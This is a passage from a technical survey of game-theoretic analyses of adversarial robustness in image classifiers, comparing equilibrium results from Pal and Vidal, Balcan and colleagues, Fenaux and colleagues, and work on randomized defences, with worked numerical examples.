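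Pal and Vidal also bound the loss from using a sample, on the assumption that the search does find a maximizer $v_n$ of $s_n$. Since $s_n(v^*)$ is at most $s_n(v_n)$,

$$s(v^*) - s(v_n) \;\le\; \big(s(v^*) - s_n(v^*)\big) + \big(s_n(v_n) - s(v_n)\big) \;\le\; 2\,\sup_v |s_n(v) - s(v)|.$$

It remains to bound the largest error of the estimate over all shifts. There are infinitely many shifts, but the $n$ flat surfaces cut a $d$-dimensional space into at most about $n^d$ regions, and all shifts in the same region protect the same sample inputs. A standard result from learning theory then gives

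$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_v |s_n(v) - s(v)| \;\le\; 4\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}.$$

The expected loss is at most twice this amount, so it goes to zero as the sample grows. One reviewer wanted a bound that holds with high probability and not just on average. Such a bound follows from McDiarmid's inequality, which Pal and Vidal quote. Replacing one sample input changes the largest error by at most $1/n$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is no more than

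$$8\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For images, the bound on the expected loss is too weak to be useful. MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, has $d = 784$ pixels per image and about 12,700 training images of the digits 0 and 1. The bound is then about 6, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 92 million images. Pal and Vidal report that the estimate converged faster in their experiments than the bound implies, and expect that a sharper analysis is possible.

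### Results on digits and clothes

Pal and Vidal trained four-layer networks to tell apart the two classes in each of the 45 pairs of digits in MNIST and each of the 45 pairs of classes in FMNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format. For every pair, they measured accuracy with the linear approximation $f_L$ in place of the network. For the digits 0 and 1, they also measured it with the network itself. Their version of PGD takes ten FGM steps, recomputing the gradient before each step and rescaling the total perturbation to the budget after it. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

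| Attack | Defence | MNIST, average of 45 pairs, linear model | FMNIST, average of 45 pairs, linear model | MNIST 0 against 1, linear model | MNIST 0 against 1, real network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| FGM | None | 53.3 | 47.4 | 48.3 | 63.0 |
| FGM | Shift | 71.2 | 67.4 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| PGD | None | 71.9 | 74.7 | 85.6 | 47.7 |
| PGD | Shift | 94.0 | 90.3 | 99.1 | 75.1 |

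In the linear-model columns, a single shift raises accuracy under FGM by about 18 percentage points on MNIST, 20 on FMNIST, and 46 on the digits 0 and 1. No attack can beat FGM when the score comes from the linear approximation, and PGD was bound to do less damage because it follows the gradients of the real network instead. Pal and Vidal nonetheless take PGD's weaker performance as support for FGM as the equilibrium attack.

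On the real network, PGD is a stronger attack than FGM, the reverse of their order under the linear approximation. With the shift in place, the network classifies 95.6% of the images correctly under FGM but only 75.1% under PGD. FGM is therefore not a best response to the shift, and the two are not an equilibrium for the real network. An attacker who takes the shift into account could do even more damage, because Pal and Vidal computed the PGD perturbations for the original images and only then added the shift. For the undefended network under PGD, accuracy under the linear approximation differs from accuracy on the real network by 37.9 points, and one reviewer therefore doubted that a payoff based on the approximation is meaningful.

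The shift still helps outside the linear model, raising the real network's accuracy under PGD from 47.7% to 75.1%, although Pal and Vidal chose it to counter FGM. They don't report accuracy on shifted images without an attack, so it is less clear how much accuracy it loses on ordinary images. In the linear model, a shift that protects an image against every attack also preserves its label when there is no attack, so the defended accuracy under FGM is a lower limit for the accuracy without an attack. This limit is reassuringly high for the digits 0 and 1, at 94.5%, but not for the average pair, at 71.2% on MNIST and 67.4% on FMNIST.

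### A defender who reacts to the perturbed input

The restriction to one shift for all inputs drew more criticism than any part of the set-up except local linearity. One reviewer could not imagine a practical case in which the defender can change the image but not the network. Another disagreed because some real defences process the input before it reaches a fixed classifier. The meta-review of Pal and Vidal's paper described the contribution as mainly theoretical. Wu and colleagues consider the restriction too strict, and their own defence computes a new perturbation for each input.

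Hedge Defense perturbs the input to increase the sum of the network's losses for all the classes. Adversarial training makes the loss for the true class change more slowly than the losses for the wrong ones, so the perturbation mostly pushes the input away from wrong classes. On one adversarially trained CIFAR10 network, the defence raised accuracy under PGD from 63.2% to 66.4%. When the attack took the defence into account, accuracy was 65.8%. That attack relied on an approximate gradient, so a better attack might remove more of the gain.

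In Pal and Vidal's game, a defender with this freedom would break the equilibrium. In the example with $f(x) = x_1$, FGM moves the +1 inputs from 0.5 to −0.5 and the −1 inputs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the two classes trade places. A defender who sees the perturbed inputs can add 1 to those at −0.5 and subtract 1 from those at 0.5, and the classifier then labels them all correctly. FGM is not a best response to this defence, because an attacker who does nothing would cause an error on every input.

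In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) describe Pal and Vidal's result as an equilibrium in a restricted model of additive noise, and say their own theorems generalize it with slightly different payoffs. They give both players much more freedom: the attacker may send any inputs the defender cannot distinguish from ordinary data, and the defender may flag inputs as suspicious. They prove that every learning task allows at least one of three things: a defence, an attack that fools all defenders with given computing resources, or a watermark, which is a hidden behaviour that identifies a model. This result concerns what exists for a task and does not extend the optimality of FGM or of a constant shift to other classifiers.

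### The two 2020 results side by side

Pinot and colleagues and Pal and Vidal reach opposite conclusions about games that sound alike, but almost every rule differs.

| | Pinot and colleagues | Pal and Vidal |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker moves | Each input, by up to $\varepsilon$ | Each input, by up to $\varepsilon$ |
| What the defender chooses | A classifier | One shift of up to $\varepsilon$ for all inputs |
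| Can the classifier change? | Yes, to the sign of any continuous function | No, although a shift has the effect of moving its boundary |
| Penalty for attacks | Yes, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 | None |
| Source of the labels | The data distribution, so both labels can occur at the same point | The classifier itself, so it makes no errors without an attack or a shift |
| How the payoff judges errors | By the classifier's real output | By a linear approximation around each input |
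| Conclusion | No pure equilibrium | FGM and a best shift form a pure equilibrium |

The comparison below, which appears in neither paper, uses the example with 60% of the inputs at 0.5 and 40% at −0.5 to show which of these differences matters most. It varies only the defender's options and the penalty. The inputs, the labels and the budget of 1 stay the same, and boundary points always count as errors.

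| | No penalty | Penalty with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender chooses one shift | Equilibrium: FGM and the shift (0.6, 0), error rate 0.4 | No pure equilibrium |
| Defender chooses any continuous classifier | Equilibrium: all inputs moved to 0 and a classifier that always outputs +1, error rate 0.4 | No pure equilibrium |

Without a penalty, both defenders have an equilibrium with the same error rate, and only the attack differs. If the defender can pick any classifier, the attacker has to move both classes to the same point, because the defender would respond to FGM by reversing the labels.

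With a penalty, no single shift is a stable choice for the defender. If $v_1$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, the attacker can cause an error on every input, and the defender does better by switching to $(0.6,\,0)$, which protects the +1 inputs wherever the attacker has moved them. If $v_1$ is above 0.5, the classifier gets the −1 inputs wrong without an attack, and the attacker cannot make it misclassify the +1 inputs. The attacker then avoids the penalty by doing nothing, so the defender does better by dropping the shift, which leaves no errors. Shifts below −0.5 fail in the same way with the classes exchanged.

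There is also no pure equilibrium when the defender can choose any continuous classifier. As in the earlier example with four inputs on a line, the attacker can reach any boundary point between the two groups. So for these inputs, whether a pure equilibrium exists depends only on the penalty, and the fixed classifier matters only because it makes FGM the attacker's best choice.

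## Equilibria when players choose from restricted sets

Restricting the players' choices can create an equilibrium if it removes every better reply, such as the flipped classifier. Pinot and colleagues mention that some earlier zero-sum models of attacks restricted the players, for example to finitely many strategies, so that the classical theorems apply.

### Linear classifiers and non-robust features

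In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee, Ravikumar and Zhang study a defender limited to linear classifiers. The defender picks a weight vector $w$ and labels an input $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x$. The attacker can change each feature of $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ without penalty.

The data must meet two assumptions: feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ for inputs labeled +1 and $-\mu_i$ for inputs labeled −1, and the features are independent given the label. A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$, since the attacker can then make its two class means equal or reverse their order. All other features are robust.

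If $\delta(x,y)$ is the perturbation of an input $x$ with label $y$, the attacker maximizes and the defender minimizes

$$U(\delta,w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w\cdot(x+\delta(x,y))\big)\big] + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w\|^2.$$

The expectation is the average hinge loss. This loss is 0 if $w\cdot(x+\delta)$ has the correct sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise it equals the amount by which the output falls short. The last term charges the defender for large weights. (Balcan and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $\rho$, but it has nothing to do with the attacker's penalty weight.)

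The Fast Gradient Sign Method is an optimal attack against a fixed $w$. Here it moves feature $i$ by $-y\varepsilon\operatorname{sgn}(w_i)$. If $w_i = 0$, changing feature $i$ has no effect.

### Why this game has an equilibrium

The existence proof (Theorem 4 of Balcan and colleagues) starts with an attack that moves every robust feature by the full budget towards the other class. The mean of each robust feature stays on the correct side of zero. The attack moves each non-robust feature only by its own mean, so that the mean becomes zero for both labels.

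A linear classifier cannot gain from a feature whose mean is zero in both classes. The hinge loss is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, adding independent, zero-mean variation to the output cannot lower the average loss. A non-zero weight on the feature also increases the penalty on weights. The defender's best response $w^*$ therefore puts zero weight on every non-robust feature. By the same inequality, the weight on a robust feature never has the wrong sign.

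The attacker cannot gain by switching either, because the attack already moves the robust features as far as possible in the harmful direction, and changing the other features does not affect the loss. The pair is therefore a pure equilibrium.

Theorem 5 states that every equilibrium classifier ignores the non-robust features. Balcan and colleagues prove this with a long case analysis, but it also follows from their Theorem 6, which has a much shorter proof. Suppose $(\delta_u,u)$ and $(\delta_v,v)$ are both equilibria. Applying the definition of an equilibrium four times gives

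$$U(\delta_v,u) \le U(\delta_u,u) \le U(\delta_u,v) \le U(\delta_v,v) \le U(\delta_v,u).$$

The chain begins and ends with the same value, so all the values in it are equal. Both $u$ and $v$ are therefore best replies to $\delta_u$. The penalty on weights makes the defender's objective strictly convex, so the defender has only one best reply and $u = v$. All equilibria therefore share one classifier, which ignores the non-robust features because the classifier in the constructed equilibrium does.

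A small instance has inputs at $(1,\,0.2)$ with the label +1 and equally many at $(-1,\,-0.2)$ with the label −1. Let $\varepsilon = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.5$, so that the second feature is non-robust. The equilibrium attack moves the +1 inputs to $(0.4,\,0)$ and the −1 inputs to $(-0.4,\,0)$. If an attack moves the two classes to $m$ and $-m$, the defender's best reply is

$$w = \frac{m}{\max(\|m\|^2,\,\rho)},$$

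which in this case is $(0.8,\,0)$. This classifier labels every input correctly under any allowed attack.

### What differs from the nonexistence theorem

This game does not meet three conditions of Pinot and colleagues' Theorem 1: attacks carry no penalty, the defender cannot choose an arbitrary continuous function, and the loss is the hinge loss instead of the error rate. Balcan and colleagues identify the lack of a penalty as the key difference.

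The small instance suggests that it is not the only important one. Suppose the attacker incurs a penalty of 0.2 per unit of the largest change to any coordinate. Against the weights $(0.8,\,0)$, moving the first feature by one unit raises the loss by 0.8, which exceeds the penalty, so the attacker still uses the full budget of 0.6. Also moving the second feature by 0.2 doesn't increase the penalty, because 0.6 remains the largest change, so the same pair is still an equilibrium. In Pinot and colleagues' penalized game, by contrast, the attacker does nothing in any pure equilibrium.

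The restriction to linear classifiers matters because the attack hides only the means of the non-robust features. In an appendix, Balcan and colleagues point out that two classes can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart. For example, a feature could be 0 for every +1 input, and 3 or −3 with equal probability for −1 inputs. Its mean is 0 in both classes, so the equilibrium classifier ignores it. A defender who could use the feature's absolute value would classify every input correctly, even against an attacker with a budget of 0.6.

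### Replies that miss the equilibrium

Balcan and colleagues then let the players alternate. The attacker makes the best attack on the current classifier, the defender computes the best weights for the attacked data, and the two repeat this. In the small instance, the sequence begins as follows:

| The +1 inputs after the attack | Defender's reply | Output at (1, 0.2) without an attack | Output under the best attack on the reply |
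|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2), no attack yet | (0.96, 0.19) | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| (0.4, −0.4) | (0.8, −0.8) | 0.64 | −0.32 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | (0.5, 1) | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| (0.4, −0.4) | (0.8, −0.8) | 0.64 | −0.32 |
| (0.4, 0), equilibrium attack | (0.8, 0) | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The first attack pushes the second feature past zero, to −0.4. The feature then predicts the opposite label, so the defender gives it a negative weight. The attacker responds by pushing the feature the other way, to 0.8, and the defender switches back to a positive weight. The defender then alternates between two classifiers forever. Each labels every unattacked input correctly and gets every input wrong under the best attack against it, whereas the equilibrium classifier would make no errors.

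The players return to the cycle even if the defender starts at the equilibrium weights $(0.8,\,0)$. Because the second weight is zero, the sign method leaves the second feature at 0.2. This attack is one of the best available, but it is not the equilibrium attack. It makes the second feature useful to the defender, who replies with $(0.8,\,0.4)$, and the next attack restarts the cycle. As with the full shift in the Gaussian example, the equilibrium requires the attacker to choose a particular attack from several equally good ones.

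Balcan and colleagues prove in general (Theorem 1) that the weight on a non-robust feature cannot be positive twice in a row, or negative twice in a row. The weights can therefore converge only if those on non-robust features go to zero. Theorem 3 gives conditions under which these weights do not go to zero, including a large number of non-robust features and a large enough $\rho$.

A defender can avoid the cycle by putting the formula for the best attack into the loss before optimizing:

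$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w\cdot x + \varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i |w_i|\big)\big] + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w\|^2.$$

Balcan and colleagues call solving the min-max problem "optimal adversarial training" and prove that the solution also ignores non-robust features. Since an equilibrium exists, this solution is the equilibrium classifier.

### Experiments on the linear game

The synthetic data of Balcan and colleagues has one robust feature, which equals the true label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust features. Each non-robust feature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.01 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. A single non-robust feature predicts the label correctly 84% of the time, and their sum is almost never wrong, but an attacker with the budget of 0.02 can reverse the sign of every mean.

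After training on 10,000 examples, the alternating method classified every test input correctly without an attack and none correctly under attack. Its weights also kept fluctuating. Optimal adversarial training was 70% accurate with and without the attack, as expected of a classifier that uses only the robust feature. The non-convergence theorem doesn't cover these data, because it requires the robust feature to be right less than half the time. The experiment is therefore evidence that non-convergence is more widespread than the theorem guarantees.

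They also trained linear classifiers to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, with 8,000 training and 1,500 test images. Neighbouring pixels are not independent given the digit, so the theory does not strictly apply. With a budget of 64 brightness steps and five gradient steps per round, optimal adversarial training reached about 80% accuracy under attack by the tenth round, compared with 20% for the alternating method. With a budget of 96 brightness steps, the accuracies were around 50% and 0%, respectively. With 128, both methods had 0% accuracy.

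With one gradient step per round, the alternating method and optimal adversarial training had similar accuracy under attack. A second step lowered the alternating method's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20. Optimal adversarial training improved slightly with more steps.

Balcan and colleagues call the similarity at one step surprising, but it follows from the formulas. If the attack stays fixed at $-y\varepsilon\operatorname{sgn}(w)$, the gradient of the hinge loss where it is positive is $-yx + \varepsilon\operatorname{sgn}(w)$. Apart from the weight penalty that both objectives share, the min-max objective has the same gradient as long as no weight is zero. So with a new attack before every step, the alternating method takes the same steps as optimal adversarial training. The two differ only when the defender keeps fitting an outdated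 attack, so the cycle is mainly a warning about longer retraining against a fixed attack, not about ordinary adversarial training.

### Existence and reachability

Whether a game has an equilibrium depends only on the strategies and payoffs, but whether players reach it also depends on how they adjust their strategies. In the linear game, two adjustment procedures lead to different outcomes even though the same equilibrium is available under both.

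In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) examine the common defence of equilibria that "the players will eventually get there". They consider deterministic rules that move continuously with the current strategies and never leave an equilibrium. They prove that for some games, every such rule fails to converge to the set of equilibria from some starting points. This result does not cover the alternating method in the linear game, because that method can leave an equilibrium.

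The proof does not carry over to finite zero-sum games. It uses a game whose equilibria form a closed loop and in which both players can gain at once. The equilibria of a finite zero-sum game cannot form such a loop, because any average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues also exclude random rules from their result, some of which come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, but only after exponential time.

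Learning can also fail to converge in zero-sum games. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) studies players who gradually shift towards strategies that have done well. If the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies with positive probability, as in matching pennies, the players almost always return repeatedly to points arbitrarily close to their starting strategies. Their average payoffs can still approach the equilibrium value, but this is little help to a player who wants to deploy one final strategy, since the last strategy may be far from the average.

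For neural networks, the outcome also depends on the details of training. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses gradient-based adversarial training of a two-layer network on structured data. The network partly learns non-robust features at first, but then stops learning them, while the robust features keep growing and eventually dominate. Exact alternating replies lead to the opposite result, although the models differ in other ways too.

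In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR10. Its accuracy under attack levelled off while the learning rate stayed constant. When they lowered the rate, accuracy under attack rose on the training images but fell on the test images. To check whether the network had learned to recognize old attacks, they tested later versions of it on adversarial images that it had misclassified at epoch 60. These versions still got fewer than 25% of the images right if the learning rate stayed constant, but got most of them right after the rate dropped.

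Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of balance between the players, in which the trainer becomes strong enough to memorize the attacks. The plateau they call a balance is not a game-theoretic equilibrium, because it lasts only while the trainer's learning rate prevents a better fit to the attacked training images. In the linear game, the defender optimizes over the whole distribution, so it cannot memorize particular images. In both cases, though, a defender who fits old attacks more closely can become more vulnerable to new ones.

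### Menus of existing models

A defender may also choose from a short list of finished models, as in the game that Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum analyse in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. The defender's model and the attacker's substitute can each be defended (trained or modified to resist attacks) or undefended.

Fenaux and colleagues collected 181 publicly available models and nine attacks to obtain the payoffs. They set aside 18 models as substitutes and attacked the rest: 12 undefended and 66 defended models for CIFAR10, and 68 undefended and 17 defended ones for ImageNet. The budget was 8 brightness steps for CIFAR10 and 4 for ImageNet. Each payoff is the average error rate across all target models of one kind. For the defended substitute, they used a model of median robustness. The table gives the error rates, in per cent, for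 VNI-FGSM, a multi-step version of the sign method designed to transfer between models.

| Attacker's substitute | CIFAR10, undefended target | CIFAR10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.55 | 15.68 | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 29.82 | 29.47 | 34.84 | 36.41 |

On CIFAR10, the game has a pure equilibrium in which the defender's model and the attacker's substitute are both defended. Accuracy under attack is then 70.53%, an error rate of 29.47%. The error rate would fall to 15.68% if the attacker switched to an undefended substitute, and rise to 29.82% if the defender switched to an undefended model.

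On ImageNet, for every pair of models the players can choose, one player can do better by switching. If both use defended models, the error rate is 36.41%, and the defender can lower it to 34.84% by deploying an undefended model. The attacker can then raise it to 58.16% by switching to an undefended substitute. The defender can lower it to 30.01% by returning to a defended model, and the attacker can raise it back to 36.41% by returning to a defended substitute.

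Randomizing stops this cycle. Suppose the defender deploys an undefended model with probability $q$. The error rate is then $58.16q + 30.01(1-q)$ if the attacker uses the undefended substitute and $34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$ if the attacker uses the other. The first rises with $q$ and the second falls. They are equal at $q = 0.2153$, where both are 36.07, and any other $q$ lets the attacker raise the error rate above 36.07 with one of the substitutes. If the attacker uses the undefended substitute 5.28% of the time, the error rate is the same for every $q$, so the defender cannot gain by changing it.

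The same reasoning works for any finite number of attacks against two kinds of model, because the maximum of finitely many lines always has a lowest point for $q$ from 0 to 1. Von Neumann's theorem extends the result to every finite zero-sum game.

### How much depends on the menu

The pure equilibrium on CIFAR10 is fragile because the defender prefers a defended model by only 0.35 percentage points, and the two error rates are averages over different sets of models. Fenaux and colleagues also report results for the least robust of their defended substitutes. With that model among the available choices, the error rate is 22.28% for undefended targets and 22.61% for defended ones, so the defender would switch to an undefended model and the pure equilibrium would disappear. Across the nine attacks, only four of the CIFAR10 games and three of the ImageNet games have a pure equilibrium.

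In a larger game, the attacker chooses the attack as well as the substitute. The pure equilibrium on CIFAR10 stays the same. On ImageNet, the attacker usually runs VNI-FGSM on a defended substitute but occasionally runs another attack on an undefended one, and the defender uses an undefended model only 11.73% of the time. Keeping the choice secret in this game lowers the defender's error rate by 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.34 when VNI-FGSM is the only attack.

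On ImageNet, the defender mixes partly because undefended models are more accurate when there is no attack, with an error rate of 24.22% compared with 28.34% for defended models. VNI-FGSM on a defended substitute raises the error rate by 10.62 percentage points for undefended targets and 8.07 for defended ones. If the payoff counted only this increase, the defender would always choose a defended model and the game would have a pure equilibrium.

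These games lack the assumption that the defender can choose any continuous classifier. The defender can only choose between two existing groups of models, and cannot train a new model on the perturbed images. The games also have no penalty for attacking, but this matters less here. If both substitutes led to changes in every image and the attacker had to use one of them, a fixed penalty per perturbed image would lower all four payoffs equally and leave the equilibria unchanged.

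## What changes when the classifier or the attacker may randomize

In the ImageNet game with two kinds of model, the defender stopped the cycle of replies by choosing between them at random. The same idea helps in the game of Pinot and colleagues, where no deterministic classifier with a decision boundary is stable. The defender fixes several classifiers and a probability for each, then makes a new random draw for every input. The attacker knows the probabilities but must choose the perturbation before the draw. A majority vote among the classifiers would still be deterministic, because it always gives the same output for the same input.

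### A random choice that beats a given classifier

Suppose the defender uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise, where $h_1$ is any classifier with a non-empty strip and $h_2$ is a best response to a best attack on $h_1$. Theorem 2 of Pinot and colleagues states that, under the mass penalty, the attacker's best score is lower against this mixture than against $h_1$ alone if $\alpha$ is greater than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$.

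The proof uses a simpler second classifier, which outputs −1 on the strip $U = P_{h_1}(\varepsilon)$ and agrees with $h_1$ everywhere else. With this classifier, only four groups of inputs could contribute a different amount to the score. The last column gives each group's share of all inputs in the Gaussian example, where $h_1$ is the sign of $x$ and the budget is 0.5.

| Inputs | Contribution against $h_1$ | Contribution against the mixture | Share in the Gaussian example |
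|---|---|---|---|
| +1 inputs in the strip | $1-\lambda$ | $1-\lambda$ | 0.075 |
| +1 inputs beyond the strip but within $\varepsilon$ of it | 0 | 0 | 0.096 |
| −1 inputs in the strip | 1 | $\alpha$ | 0.046 |
| −1 inputs that the attack on $h_1$ moves into the strip | $1-\lambda$ | $\alpha-\lambda$ | 0.075 |

The attacker can still move the +1 inputs in the strip across the old boundary, where both classifiers are wrong, so their contribution stays the same. The +1 inputs beyond the strip are now vulnerable, because $h_2$ misclassifies them if the attacker moves them into the strip. But this succeeds only with probability $1-\alpha$, which is less than the penalty $\lambda$, so the attacker does not move them. The defender gains on the −1 inputs. Those already in the strip used to be certain errors and are now errors only when the defender draws $h_1$. Moving other −1 inputs into the strip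 now succeeds only with probability $\alpha$, but the penalty is the same as before.

If $U^-$ is the set where the −1 inputs in the last row start, the score falls by

$$(1-\alpha)\,\nu_{-1}\big[\mu_{-1}(U)+\mu_{-1}(U^-)\big].$$

This is positive because the full-support assumption guarantees some −1 inputs in the strip.

In the Gaussian example, the second classifier is a threshold at 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the saving is $0.4 \times (0.046 + 0.075) = 0.048$, and the attacker's best score falls from 0.234 to 0.185. The true best response to the attack flips the strips on both sides of the boundary, but mixing in that classifier with the same probability lowers the score only to 0.197.

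Pinot and colleagues assume that the attacker does not randomize. This doesn't weaken the theorem, because a randomized attack's score against a known mixture of classifiers is an average of deterministic attacks' scores, so it can't exceed the best of them.

In their Theorem 3 for the norm penalty, the second classifier flips only the part of the strip at least some distance $\delta$ from the points beyond it. The first classifier's weight $\alpha$ must then exceed $1-\lambda\delta$, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.25$, the second classifier's probability must be below 0.125. If the defender uses a threshold at 0.25 for 10% of inputs and the sign of $x$ for the rest, the attacker's best score under the norm penalty falls only from 0.289 to 0.279.

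### Why the size of the penalty matters

If attacks carry no penalty, the mixture of the thresholds 0 and 0.5 is slightly worse than the sign of $x$, with an error rate under attack of 0.317 instead of 0.309. The full shift is the best attack on both thresholds, so randomizing between them does not protect any input. The mixture's error rate is therefore the weighted average of the two thresholds' error rates, $0.6 \times 0.309 + 0.4 \times 0.329$.

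The condition on $\alpha$ reflects this. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, $\alpha$ must approach 1, and the second classifier disappears from the mixture. In the Gaussian example, the saving under the mass penalty stays below $0.121$ times the smaller of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ for all the weights that Theorem 2 allows. It is largest at $\lambda = 0.5$, where it approaches 0.060, and falls to zero as $\lambda$ approaches 0 or 1. Near 1, the penalty leaves little for randomization to prevent, while even a small chance of success makes an attack worthwhile when $\lambda$ is near 0.

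The defender can do even better by choosing both classifiers in the mixture. With $\lambda = 0.5$, suppose the defender uses a fair coin to choose between a threshold at −0.25 and one at 0.25. As in the coin toss between the sign of $x$ and the flipped classifier, no allowed move can raise the chance of an error by more than 0.5, and the penalty cancels that gain, so the attacker does not benefit from moving points. The score is therefore the mixture's error rate without an attack, 0.166. This is slightly above the Bayes error of 0.159 and far below the best deterministic classifier's 0.234.

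This coin toss and the decision not to attack are almost an equilibrium. The attacker cannot gain by changing strategy, and the defender can gain only 0.007, by always using the sign of $x$. If the defender did that, the attacker would start attacking again.

### The general result on mixed equilibria

Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when both players randomize. Meunier and colleagues answered the question for free attacks. In their game the defender picks a probability distribution $\mu$ over a given set $\Theta$ of classifiers. The attacker picks a distribution $Q$ of perturbed inputs and may split the inputs at one point among several destinations within the budget. If the loss $\ell$ is bounded and never jumps down at a limit of inputs, their Theorem 1 states that

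$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\theta,(x,y)) \;=\; \max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\theta,(x,y)),$$

where the expectation is over a classifier $\theta$ drawn from $\mu$ and a perturbed input drawn from $Q$. The error rate meets these conditions if the decision functions are continuous.

The attacker always has a distribution that attains the maximum on the right, but the defender may only get arbitrarily close to the infimum on the left. An approximate mixed equilibrium therefore exists for every positive tolerance, and an exact one exists whenever some $\mu$ attains the infimum. Such a $\mu$ exists if $\Theta$ is finite, because the risk under attack is then a continuous function of finitely many probabilities, or if $\Theta$ is compact and the loss never jumps up at a limit of classifiers. The error rate can jump up this way when points on the decision boundary count as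 errors, so the theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria for a continuous family of neural networks.

A defender who moves second gains nothing by randomizing, because the best single classifier against a known attack does at least as well as any mixture. The max-min value is therefore the same for deterministic and randomized defenders, and randomizing the classifier can lower only the min-max value. By Theorem 1, it lowers the min-max value to the max-min value. When only the attacker may randomize, the gap between the two values is thus how much the defender could lower the min-max value by randomizing too.

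The argument for equal values still works when attacks carry a penalty, as it does with convex losses. So if both players may randomize, the game of Pinot and colleagues has an approximate equilibrium for every tolerance, even though their Theorem 1 rules out a pure equilibrium. In the Gaussian example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the common value is at least 0.159, which the attacker guarantees by doing nothing, and at most 0.166, which the classifier guarantees with the coin toss.

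### A gain that depends on the available classifiers

Meunier and colleagues motivate randomization with the example in which half of all inputs are at 0 (label −1) and a quarter each are at −1 and 1 (label +1). In their version, the budget is 1 instead of 0.5, and the defender can use only two classifiers: $f_1$ outputs +1 only to the left of −0.5, and $f_2$ outputs +1 only to the right of 0.5.

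Without an attack, each classifier gets a quarter of the inputs wrong. Under attack, each gets everything wrong. The attacker moves the +1 inputs to 0, where both classifiers output −1, and moves the −1 inputs to −1 against $f_1$ or to 1 against $f_2$. If the defender tosses a fair coin, the attacker has to guess which way to move the −1 inputs and is right half the time. The error rate drops from 1 to

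$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac34.$$

The attacker needs to randomize as well. If the attacker moved all the −1 inputs to 1, a defender who knew this would always use $f_1$ and classify them all correctly, for an error rate of 1/2. If the attacker moves half of them each way, both classifiers have an error rate of 3/4, and neither player can gain by switching.

As with the smaller budget, a classifier that always outputs −1 has an error rate of 1/2, which no other classifier can beat. The improvement from 1 to 3/4 therefore helps only a defender restricted to $f_1$ and $f_2$.

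For two classes and free attacks, this is true in general. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, show that for every randomized classifier some deterministic one is at least as robust. A short argument explains why. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the randomized classifier outputs +1 at $x$. For each level $t$ between 0 and 1, let $h_t$ be the deterministic classifier that outputs +1 exactly where $p(x) > t$. The best attack on a +1 input moves it to the point within reach where $p$ is lowest. That move is also the best attack on every $h_t$, because if $h_t$ outputs −1 anywhere within reach, it does so where $p$ is lowest. The same holds for −1 inputs and the highest value of $p$. (If $p$ does not attain these values, the attacker can get arbitrarily close to them.) With $W$ for the error rate under the best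 attack,

$$W(p) = \int_0^1 W(h_t)\,dt.$$

The randomized classifier is thus exactly as robust as the average $h_t$, and at least one $h_t$ is no worse than the average. In the example, $p$ is 1/2 outside the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 and 0 inside it. For $t$ below 1/2, $h_t$ outputs +1 on both sides of the interval and has an error rate of 1 under attack. For higher $t$, it always outputs −1 and has an error rate of 1/2. The average is 3/4, which matches the randomized classifier's error rate under attack.

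This result is consistent with the theorem of Pydi and Jog, which provides an optimal deterministic classifier for the same setting. The argument fails when attacks carry a penalty. An attacker who faces a known $h_t$ incurs the penalty only for moves that work against it, but an attacker who faces the mixture incurs it before knowing whether the move will work. In the Gaussian example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the thresholds 0 and 0.5 score 0.234 and 0.259. Their weighted average is 0.244, but the mixture scores 0.185.

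Defenders in practice do have restricted options, since they can only train certain kinds of model. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a random choice among given classifiers to be useful. For two classifiers and free attacks, the condition follows from a short calculation. Let $D$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same perturbation. On these inputs the attacker has to pick one classifier and will pick the more probable one, so

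$$W_{\mathrm{mix}} = \alpha\,W(h_1) + (1-\alpha)\,W(h_2) - \min(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,D.$$

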